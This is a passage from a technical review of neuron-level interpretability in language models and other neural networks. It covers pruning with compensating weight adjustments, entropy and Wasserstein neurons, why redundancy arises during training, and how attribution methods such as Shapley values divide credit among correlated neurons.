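The harm from moving the readers forward might not be specific to readers either. Any departure from the LP ranking could be harmless when half the neurons remain and harmful when few do. Applying the same factors to randomly chosen neurons would test this. Protecting readers improved performance, which is better evidence that they matter, but the benefit varied widely between models. At 70%, protection reduced perplexity by 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and 19% in Mistral-7B, but by 5% or less in Qwen2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

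The model also barely works at a perplexity of 629, so what it depends on at that point may reveal little about the intact model. Because nobody adjusted the remaining weights, the surviving neurons may still have carried the readers' signal in a form that later layers couldn't use. The study did not test whether the readers are interpretable.

### Deleting neurons and adjusting the others

Engineers were adjusting the remaining weights when pruning well before large language models existed. In *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, Srinivas and Babu (2015) delete one of two neurons that have identical input weights and add its output weight to the other's, a step they call "surgery".

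For neurons that are only similar, with input weights wᵢ and wⱼ, they show that deleting neuron j and adding its output weight aⱼ to neuron i's changes the output by a mean squared amount of at most

aⱼ² ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² E‖x‖²

where x is the layer's input. The last factor is the same for every pair, so the method repeatedly deletes the neuron from the pair with the smallest product of the first two. It requires no data. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, removing 420 of the 500 neurons in one layer reduced accuracy only from 99.06% to 98.35%. Removing 420 at random reduced it to 91.37%.

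Srinivas and Babu also ran the method without surgery on a small spam classifier, and it broke down completely. The network's output depended on the deleted neurons' contribution, even though similar neurons remained that could have supplied it.

A single similar neuron is a poor substitute if the deleted one is predictable only from many others. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, therefore use interpolative decomposition to approximate each deleted neuron's activations as a linear combination of those of all the kept neurons. They choose the kept neurons one at a time, each time adding the one with the largest part that those already chosen can't predict. They then fold the coefficients into the next layer's weights. *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization* (2022) instead chooses the neurons that can best reconstruct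 the next layer's inputs. This takes output weights into account, so an error in predicting a neuron matters little if that neuron's output weights are small.

FLAP, a language-model method published in 2023, makes a much simpler adjustment. It adds the deleted neurons' average output to the layer's bias and leaves the write directions unchanged. *COEC* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant can't correct an error that depends on the input.

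### How much the adjustment recovers in language models

We can estimate how much of the damage from deleting neurons came from losing output that the remaining neurons could supply by comparing the loss after the same deletions with and without adjusting the remaining weights. *GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on LLaMA-2-7B. It used ridge regression to predict the original activations from the kept ones, then multiplied the next weight matrix by the regression coefficients. For feed-forward neurons, this is the adjustment derived earlier, without an intercept.

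The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for two ways of choosing what to delete. Structured Wanda scores neurons by the size of their weights and activations and doesn't adjust for the deletions. FLAP already restores the mean, so the last column for FLAP mainly shows the effect of also restoring variation that the kept neurons can predict.

| Share deleted | Wanda | Wanda, adjusted | Fall in loss (nats) | FLAP | FLAP, adjusted | Fall in loss (nats) |
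|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.18 | 5.75 | 0.07 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 9.18 | 7.45 | 0.21 | 8.85 | 8.08 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 171.29 | 18.85 | 2.21 | 16.67 | 13.45 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 1,839.20 | 408.68 | 1.50 | 490.85 | 71.63 | 1.92 |

The adjustment helped in every row. At 50% pruning, it cut Wanda's perplexity by a factor of nine, so much of the damage came from losing output that the remaining neurons could have produced. But much damage remained. If the intact model's perplexity was at most 5.75, the lowest figure in the table, the adjustment undid no more than 45% of the rise in loss from Wanda at 30% pruning and no more than 65% at 50%.

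The regression could use only the neurons that were left, so these percentages don't measure how predictable individual neurons are from all the others. Tang and colleagues also deleted attention heads and refitted each layer after pruning the earlier ones, so the regression describes the activations of a partly pruned model rather than those of the intact model.

The adjustment sometimes made the model worse on other text. When Wanda had deleted 70%, the adjustment lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text but raised it on web text from 509 to 2,127. With FLAP at 50%, it lowered perplexity but also reduced average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks from 50.4% to 49.6%. The corresponding average for Wanda rose from 39.3% to 46.9%.

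To limit overfitting, Yu and colleagues adjust the remaining weights using only rotations and a controlled rescaling. When they deleted 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons and attention groups using a version of Wanda, this adjustment reduced perplexity from 14.35 to 10.89. If the intact model's perplexity is 6.2, as Cherilyn and Safaai measured, the adjustment undid about a third of the rise in loss.

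Yu and colleagues also compared their rotations with FLAP's constant, using FLAP's choice of deletions for both. With 10% and 20% deleted, the constant gave lower perplexity in five of six models. With 30% deleted, the rotations gave lower perplexity in all six. FLAP tends to delete neurons whose activations vary little, so at low deletion rates the mean is nearly all that the deleted neurons contribute. At higher rates, it also has to delete neurons whose variation matters.

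Mixture-of-experts models allow a similar comparison with larger units, because their feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) removes half the experts in three models and replaces each with a constant. It then measures how much of the remaining damage other replacements undo on new text. The best replacement undid 34%, and one made the damage about 3% worse. Whether a replacement helped or hurt could depend on the text. In one model, sending tokens to the surviving experts instead raised perplexity on Wikipedia text but undid 15 to 18% of the damage on two collections of web text.

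None of these experiments selected neurons because they were predictable or unexplained. A more direct test would put each neuron's regression error ε in place of its activation in the loss proxy:

½ E[(εᵢsᵢ)²]

If a neuron scores high on LP but low on this second score, the model would rely on it, though the other neurons could mostly supply its contribution. Such neurons would be good candidates for comparing zero ablation with adjusted deletion.

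### Retraining after removal

Retraining can recover much more performance than a linear adjustment can, but the recovery is harder to interpret. An adjustment to W_down can only reuse the activations that remain, while retraining can also change what the remaining neurons respond to and move the lost computation to another layer. A model that recovers after retraining may have relearned what the deleted neurons did, even if no other neuron carried that information before.

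Even a small amount of training can reduce the damage from pruning. In *PCC* (2026), removing whole layers from LLaMA3-8B raised perplexity from 6.13 to 57.77. Rescaling 0.5% of the model's channels (probably coordinates of the residual stream here, rather than neurons) lowered it to 33.53. Training a linear correction for the same share of channels lowered it to 27.74. Rescaling reversed 24% of the increase in loss, and the trained correction reversed 33%.

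Chee and colleagues show why regaining the original accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted neurons were redundant. They used several methods to compress an image classifier to half its computation, then retrained each compressed network. The original classified 93.6% of test images correctly, and the compressed networks scored between 93.2% and 93.6%. Even the network with randomly deleted parts recovered, so recovery didn't depend on deleting only redundant parts.

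They also measured how often each pruned network gave the same answer as the original, whether right or wrong. The networks pruned at random or by weight size agreed with the original on 93.2% of images, barely above the 93.0% for a separate network trained from scratch. The network pruned by interpolative decomposition agreed on 97.3%. It was retrained for 60 passes through the data, against 200 for the one pruned by weight size, which may account for part of the difference. However, a version that added another compression method, without retraining the whole network, still agreed on 95.9%.

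Retraining also restores only the abilities needed for the retraining data. In another experiment, Chee and colleagues left one of the ten image classes out of the data used for compression. Without any retraining, the network pruned by interpolative decomposition lost a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class. Pruning by weight size destroyed almost all accuracy on that class, and retraining on the other nine classes restored accuracy on those nine but not on the missing one. A language model could similarly return to its original average loss while remaining much worse at a kind of text missing from the retraining data.

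An experimenter who wants to use retraining as evidence of redundancy could retrain only the pruned layer's W_down. Any recovery would then have to come from activations that the remaining neurons already had. The intact model should get the same retraining as a control, because training on text similar to the test text could lower the loss even with no neurons removed.

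## Neurons whose role was found only by looking beyond their inputs

Ablation and pruning can show that a neuron contributes to a model's performance, but not how. The texts that activate the neuron most may not show this either. In several cases, researchers found a neuron's role by examining its output or its negative activations instead, so a neuron reported to have "no clear role" may have one that the search missed.

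### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond to something recognisable matter more than others. They studied image classifiers, and by "unit" they meant either a single hidden unit or, in convolutional networks, the responses of one filter across the whole image. They scored each unit's selectivity for a class of images:

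selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of beds and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

The researchers then zeroed units one at a time. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

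A unit with low class selectivity may still have a clear role, such as detecting curved edges, which appear in every class. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts a unit's partial information about many classes, but they did not test selectivity for features such as edges.

Average accuracy can also hide what a selective unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy over all classes, but found that it often severely reduces accuracy on a few of them. For instance, removing a unit that responds to beds greatly reduced accuracy on classes related to beds.

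In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed many neurons cumulatively, because removing one often has too small an effect to learn from. When they ranked all the neurons in a digit classifier together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, the more informative and more selective neurons mattered more.

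They reconcile the two results with Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons, higher selectivity generally goes with less damage. Real networks can resemble this example because selectivity tends to rise with depth, and Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage.

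Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, it was still negative in early layers and close to zero in later ones. Redundancy may explain part of the difference, since selective neurons that duplicate one another seem unimportant when removed one at a time. Amjad and colleagues found that individual neurons generally carried more information about the class in deeper layers, although the total information in a layer can't increase with depth. This suggests that later layers are more redundant, with neurons sharing more of that information. But sharing information about the class does not imply that one neuron's activation predicts another's, and Amjad and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

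Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a more basic objection. An ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such units at all. They therefore changed the training instead, minimising

classification loss − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one CIFAR-10 network, the penalty reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a network trained on a harder set of images, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, made the networks perform worse.

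Ablation still tests whether a finished model relies on a neuron, but this objection limits what we can conclude from it about predictable neurons in general. Even if removing these neurons from a language model greatly harms its performance, a model trained with a penalty on predictability might perform just as well without any.

In language models, too, the clarity of a neuron's role is only loosely related to its importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses a well-known neuron in a recurrent network (an older type of language model) that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Another team, however, found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Being able to describe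 what a neuron responds to is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking that the model needs it.

### Reading what a neuron writes

In the last few layers of a language model, a neuron's write direction is often easier to interpret than its inputs. The model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the tokens' probabilities. Multiplying a neuron's write direction by the same matrix therefore approximates the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit.

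Gurnee and colleagues used this method in GPT-2 medium and found neurons that raise the scores of a recognisable group of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050. Other neurons lower the scores of a group, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. These suppressing neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. The researchers suggest that they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Someone who saw only that a neuron was active before years could easily conclude that it promotes years when it actually suppresses them.

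Some neurons act on attention heads instead. An attention head can in effect switch off by attending only to the first token of the text, because it usually copies very little from that token. In GPT-2 medium, one neuron in layer 4 pushes a head in the next attention layer towards this state. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. The neuron therefore reduces the head's output, a role that would be hard to guess from the texts that activate the neuron.

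Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether other neurons in the same model predict any of these neurons.

### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium works through the final normalisation. They called it an entropy neuron because it changes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. It had the 15th-largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons, despite a training penalty on large weights, yet it had seemed to do almost nothing. Its direct effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's, and only this variation matters, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. No later layer could respond to it either.

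The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Normalisation then divides the whole stream by a number proportional to its length, so everything else in the stream shrinks. The differences between logits shrink by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more even but leaves the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged.

Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3 and gives one token log-odds of 4 over its only rival, or a probability of 98.2%. The neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4, which brings the total length to 5. Normalisation then leaves the rest at three fifths of its previous size, so the log-odds fall to 2.4 and the probability to 91.7%. This raises the loss by 0.07 nats if the favoured token is correct and lowers it by 1.53 nats if the rival is. The original probability implied an error rate of 1.8%,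 so the neuron improves the average loss if the model was overconfident enough that the favoured token is wrong more than about 4.3% of the time.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains why the write direction has so little direct effect. The researchers used singular value decomposition to rank directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. From about the 755th direction onwards, the response was close to zero. The six entropy neurons they selected in the last layer wrote almost entirely into these final directions, which they call an effective null space.

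To separate the direct effect from the effect of normalisation, the researchers set a neuron to its mean value and calculated the loss in two ways. For the total effect, the model normalised the altered stream as usual. For the direct effect, they kept the original divisor, so the neuron could not rescale anything. They then averaged the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text and calculated

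share due to normalisation = 1 − (direct effect / total effect)

For 100 randomly selected neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it. The neurons that wrote most heavily into the null space also had the largest share of their effect due to normalisation. The same relationship held in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, and results in five other models were broadly consistent.

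This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the absolute change in loss can't show that a neuron helps, because a neuron that only added noise could also have a large total effect. Better evidence comes from a test on neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, in which the researchers lowered the activation to its mean wherever it was higher. The test showed that the neuron works as a hedge, since lowering its activation slightly reduced the loss on tokens the model had predicted correctly but raised it on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong.

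The measured effects must come from variation in the neurons' activations, because mean ablation preserves any constant the neurons add to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov had noticed such neurons earlier and speculated that the neurons might just add a constant, which this result rules out.

Entropy neurons can also work in opposition. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two write directions is −0.886) and makes predictions more confident. Simple algebra shows how this could happen. If the stream already contains an amount r along some direction of unit length, adding u changes the squared length of the stream by

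(r + u)² − r² = u² + 2ru

This is negative if u has the opposite sign from r and is less than twice the size of r, in which case the addition shortens the residual stream vector. Such shortening might also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised an entropy neuron's activation. The effect of ablating such a neuron therefore depends on what other components have written along the same line.

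Researchers have also found part of what activates neuron 2378. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, they took 100 sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one. A language model can predict the second copy with great confidence by using induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier copy and continue it. When the researchers lowered the neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. When they instead disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first copy. The neuron partly responds to a signal that the text is repeating itself, which can happen with any subject matter, so a list of its most activating texts might look random even though its activation has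 a clear cause.

The main experiments did not test whether entropy neurons are predictable from other neurons. Four of the six changed their average activation when the text began to repeat, so they may be correlated on such texts, but this does not show that any of them can be predicted with a high R².

The same study describes token-frequency neurons, which move a prediction towards or away from the overall word frequencies in the training text. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of language models, ablating these neurons had much less effect on the loss when the researchers kept the logits fixed along the direction that represents token frequency. One of the neurons suppresses common tokens. This makes the model less confident, because it otherwise predicts those tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. Here too, the main experiments did not test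 whether these neurons can be predicted from other neurons.

### Wasserstein neurons

The usual search can also miss a neuron's role because it looks only at large positive values. SiLU and GELU, unlike ReLU, turn a negative input into a small negative output. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use these outputs.

They studied "Wasserstein neurons", which earlier work had identified by the distribution of their pre-activations, the numbers that enter the nonlinearity. In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's pre-activation is its entry of g. The researchers rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured their Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form one. Neurons with a large distance also tend to give very different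 values to similar inputs.

The researchers then replaced g with max(g, 0) in the top 1% of neurons in each layer. This removes only small negative values, since SiLU never goes below about −0.28. Extending the change to the top 2% still doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while in Qwen3 8B the same effect took the top 5%. Altering the same number of random neurons did far less damage.

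An intervention that raises perplexity a lot could harm any ability, so the researchers needed a control that raised it equally. They applied the same intervention to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, increasing the number of neurons until perplexity matched. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

They tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE, in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. They also used eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and reading. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column averages the eight benchmarks.

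| Model | Negative values removed from | BLiMP | TSE | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama | Top 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama | Matched control | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | None | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Mistral | Top 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| Mistral | Matched control | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | None | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen | Top 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
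| Qwen | Matched control | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, altering the Wasserstein neurons mainly harmed grammar, while the control intervention mainly harmed the other abilities. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it rules out the explanation that grammar tests are more sensitive to any damage. In Qwen, the Wasserstein neurons still mattered more for grammar, but the two interventions reduced performance on the other benchmarks about equally.

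Apart from the shape of the distributions, the control also differs from the main intervention by making small changes to many neurons instead of larger changes to a few. A useful comparison would pair the Wasserstein neurons with an equally small set of important neurons whose distributions are close to a bell curve. If changing that set damaged grammar just as much, the shape of the distribution would not be what distinguishes neurons that matter for grammar.

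Kong and colleagues looked for the neurons' role by comparing pairs of inputs. For one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, they took 1,000 random pairs of tokens from real text and found those whose inputs were similar but whose pre-activations were far apart. The ten pairs furthest apart mostly involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative. Pythia uses GELU, which turns −0.5 into −0.15 but −3 into −0.004, so later layers still receive different values. The texts with the highest activations would not show this difference.

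A further test suggests that the sign of these values matters. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons but kept their magnitude, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, which was worse than zeroing them. However, reversing a value also gives later layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so the test does not measure how much information the negative values carry.

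Kong and colleagues did not test whether other neurons predict the Wasserstein neurons. Any such test should use the activations that reach W_down, because most pre-activations are exact linear combinations of the others.

### Neurons that may have no role of their own

An entropy neuron's function takes one sentence to describe, even if its inputs seem to have nothing in common. Some neurons that researchers now call unexplained probably have similar functions that nobody has looked for, though it doesn't follow that every neuron does.

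The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained with a penalty on selectivity are a counterexample. Their units had almost no preference for any class, yet they classified images nearly as well as networks trained without the penalty. The information about the class must have been spread over combinations of units. The penalty could have moved the selectivity from single units to fixed mixtures of them, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective mixtures, and these were less selective too. In such a network, no particular unit can usefully be said to stand for a class, although it might still have a describable role in detecting edges or textures.

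In the cancelling pair described earlier, the second neuron's only use is to remove part of the first neuron's output, so we can't describe its function without mentioning the first. In a real layer, the same job might involve hundreds of neurons with different coefficients, and then no short description of one neuron would be informative.

Gurnee and colleagues take the rarity of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because a neuron could have a clear function in one model and have no counterpart in another.

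Leavitt and Morcos propose a more direct test for features that researchers already know how to identify. An experimenter would remove single neurons selective for a feature, separately remove a combination of neurons that represents it, and compare the damage on inputs that contain the feature. If removing the combination does more harm, the network relies more on the combination than on the individual neurons. The two removals should change the layer's output by similar amounts, since a larger change might do more harm just because of its size.

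The test has no obvious starting point for a neuron with no known feature. Researchers can examine the neuron's write direction, its effect through normalisation, its negative values and the texts where other neurons fail to predict it. If none of these reveals a role, the neuron may have no role of its own, or it may have a kind of role that nobody has thought to look for.

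## How training and attribution divide credit among correlated neurons

"Credit assignment" in neural networks has two meanings. During training, it means calculating how each weight should change to lower the loss, which gradient descent does at every step. After training, it means trying to divide a finished model's output or performance among its components. Both are difficult to interpret when neurons are correlated. Training can spread one function over several neurons that could each have performed it alone, and attribution methods then give different estimates of how much each neuron contributed.

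### What a neuron's gradient depends on

As before, let d be the gradient of the loss L with respect to a feed-forward layer's output y at one token. Since y is the sum of uᵢvᵢ over all the neurons, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂uᵢ = vᵢ · d  and  ∂L/∂vᵢ = uᵢd

The first expression, which also appears in the loss proxy, determines how training adjusts the neuron's input weights, and the second determines how it adjusts the write direction. Neither has a term for whether another neuron does the same job. Other neurons affect these expressions only through d, which depends on the layer's total output. When one neuron reduces the error, the gradient shrinks for every neuron that could have reduced it, including any that could have done so better.

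As long as two neurons have the same activation on every input, their write directions v₁ and v₂ get the same gradient. Gradient descent then changes both by the same amount, so the difference v₁ − v₂ stays constant. If v₁ and v₂ differ, the activations can diverge, because the gradients for the neurons' input weights depend on v₁ · d and v₂ · d respectively, where d is the loss gradient at the layer's output.

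### Two neurons that share one job

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation u, which is 1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the other half. They write w₁u and w₂u along the same direction, and the loss is lowest when the total is exactly u. The loss is then

½(w₁u + w₂u − u)² = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Both weights have the gradient w₁ + w₂ − 1, so each step changes them equally. If training starts at (0.1, 0), the gradient is −0.9, and a step of size 0.25 moves the weights to (0.325, 0.225). Their difference stays at 0.1 until training ends at (0.55, 0.45), where the loss is zero.

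Each neuron now predicts the other with an R² of 1, but the model uses both. Removing the first raises the loss to ½(0.55)², or 0.151, removing the second raises it to 0.101, and removing both raises it to 0.5. As with any duplicates, an engineer could remove one without raising the loss by adding its weight to the other's.

The damage from removing a neuron also depends on where training starts. Starting from (2, −2), training ends at (2.5, −1.5), which gives exactly the same output as (0.55, 0.45). Removing the first neuron then increases the loss by 3.125, compared with 0.151 for (0.55, 0.45). Two models can therefore behave identically before an ablation but respond to it very differently.

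Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting point by making the weights of duplicate neurons equal. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), both weights end training at 1/(2 + λ). They are equal because an equal split gives the smallest sum of squares for a given total.

This result assumes fixed activations, but in a real network the input weights train too. Suppose neuron i reads a signal with weight aᵢ and writes it with weight bᵢ, so it contributes aᵢbᵢ. If aᵢ and bᵢ start out equal and the steps are small, each contribution grows in proportion to its current size. The ratio between two neurons' contributions, rather than the difference, then stays constant, so contributions that start at 0.1 and 0.01 end at 0.91 and 0.09. Weight decay shrinks both by the same proportion, so it doesn't make them more equal.

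Experiments on small networks also suggest that penalties on weights can concentrate the work in a few neurons rather than spread it evenly. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained classifiers with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Some had an L2 penalty (the kind used above), some had an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and some had neither. Removing the 40 neurons that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance with either penalty, but only to 50% without one. Removing the other 160 had no effect on the penalised networks.

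### Dropout and noise as causes of redundancy

Wang and colleagues, who found the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout might cause redundancy. This training method sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step and scales up the rest to compensate.

The two-neuron example shows why this is plausible. If each activation survives with probability p, the expected loss becomes

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½ × ((1 − p)/p) × (w₁² + w₂²)

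The dropout penalty has the same form as weight decay, so it favours an equal split of weight between two identical neurons. Having a second copy also lowers the loss. If each neuron is kept with probability p = 0.9, the lowest expected loss is 0.050 with one neuron and 0.026 with two. Independent noise in the two activations has the same effect, with the noise variance replacing (1 − p)/p in the penalty. This fits one of the explanations that Gurnee and colleagues gave for near-duplicate neurons, that their combined output is more accurate.

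*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that self-repair doesn't require dropout. The researchers tested Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without any dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the support that the model's top prediction lost.

Dropout could still increase redundancy in models that use it, but testing this would require comparing models that differ only in dropout. McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss. They did not test this conjecture, and their ablations provide little evidence about duplicated neurons because they removed whole layers.

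Redundancy may not need a special cause. The two neurons above come to share a function without dropout, noise or weight decay, only because both receive the same gradient until the error is gone.

### Dividing the credit afterwards

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, ablates one component at a time. In the example, it assigns 0.151 to the first neuron and 0.101 to the second. These add up to about half of the 0.5 that the pair contributes, and the rest comes from the interaction between them.

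Gradient-based methods such as attribution patching take less compute, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that these methods can miss components the output depends on. In the example, the gradient of the loss is zero at the end of training, so multiplying each activation by its gradient gives both neurons a score of zero.

The same problem can affect a full-sized model. At a minimum of the training loss, the average of uᵢd over the training text is zero for every neuron, since otherwise changing vᵢ would lower the loss. The average of gradient times activation is vᵢ · (average of uᵢd), so it is also zero, however much the model depends on the neuron. With weight decay, the average of gradient times activation depends only on the length of the write direction. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, but a ranking based on this average would still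 be a poor measure of importance. Researchers can avoid the problem by attributing something other than the average loss, such as the margin between two answers, or by squaring gradient times activation at each token, as the loss proxy does.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let V(S) be the model's performance when only the neurons in the set S are present. The Shapley value of neuron i is

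φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where S contains the neurons that come before i in the order. In the example, adding the first neuron to an empty layer lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.101, a gain of 0.399. Adding it after the second lowers the loss from 0.151 to 0, a gain of 0.151. The average is 0.275. The same calculation gives 0.225 for the second neuron, and the two values add up to exactly 0.5.

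Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient as all the activations move together from their replacement values to their real ones. Here it also gives 0.275 and 0.225. The two methods agree because the loss is quadratic, but they can differ in other cases.

### Why the methods disagree

The table applies the methods to three more pairs. In the second row, either neuron alone gives full performance, as with min(1, u₁ + u₂) when both activations are 1. In the third row, both neurons are necessary, as with u₁u₂. The last row is the cancelling pair from earlier, with activations a + s and a, where performance is the reduction in mean squared error from writing s correctly.

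| Pair | Leave-one-out | Gradient × activation | Shapley value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates at (0.55, 0.45) | 0.151 and 0.101 | 0 and 0 | 0.275 and 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Cancelling pair | 101 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one neuron and changing nothing else. When either neuron in a pair is enough, it correctly gives zero for each, although deleting both would severely hurt performance. Gradient times activation can misestimate the effect of deletion because it ignores curvature. The Shapley value gives each neuron a share of the total effect, but the shares are the same whether either neuron is enough or both are necessary.

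For two neurons, each neuron's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect plus half the interaction I. The interaction belongs to the pair, and nothing in the model determines how to divide it. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the division by axioms. Neurons that are interchangeable in every possible subset must get equal credit, a neuron that never changes performance must get none, and credit for the sum of two performance measures must equal the sum of the credits for each. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole total that satisfies these axioms. The axioms are reasonable requirements for fairness, but credit divided this way need not predict the effect of an intervention.

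In the cancelling pair, an extreme example, the second neuron has a Shapley value of 0 because it adds as much error when it is alone as it removes when it is added after the first neuron. Yet deleting it from the pair raises the squared error from 0 to 100, while deleting both neurons raises it only to 1. A Shapley value near zero therefore doesn't show that a neuron is safe to remove.

An entirely redundant input can also have a positive Shapley value. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three inputs in a chain, each equal to the one before plus some noise, and an outcome that depends directly only on the third. Once the third is known, the other two add nothing. Their Shapley values are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the third, because they help in orders where they come first.

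Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average over orders with the minimum, so that an input counts as redundant if it adds nothing in at least one order. This works if an input that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. They suggest the method could extend to units inside a network, but neurons can violate that condition. If two neurons help only when both are present, each adds nothing alone, so the minimum is zero for both.

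A neuron's Shapley value also shrinks as more neurons do the same job. If any one of ten neurons can provide the full performance gain of 1, each gets a value of 0.1. Deleting every neuron with a value below 0.2 would remove all ten and lose the whole gain. This matters especially for predictable neurons, some of which may score low only because many others do the same thing.

The division of credit also depends on where training starts. If the example had started at (0, 0.1) instead of (0.1, 0), the second neuron would have ended with the larger weight and the larger share of the credit. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue more generally that if equally good training runs rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same across runs and avoid ties. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found rankings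 that were unstable in this way in 68% of them.

The paper is a preprint about inputs, and its result doesn't transfer directly to neurons. Neuron 500 in one training run doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another, so researchers would first have to match neurons between runs. Gurnee and colleagues found close matches for only a small minority. The lesson still applies within one model, where a small difference between the scores of two near-duplicate neurons may reflect only their random starting weights.

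### The cost of Shapley values

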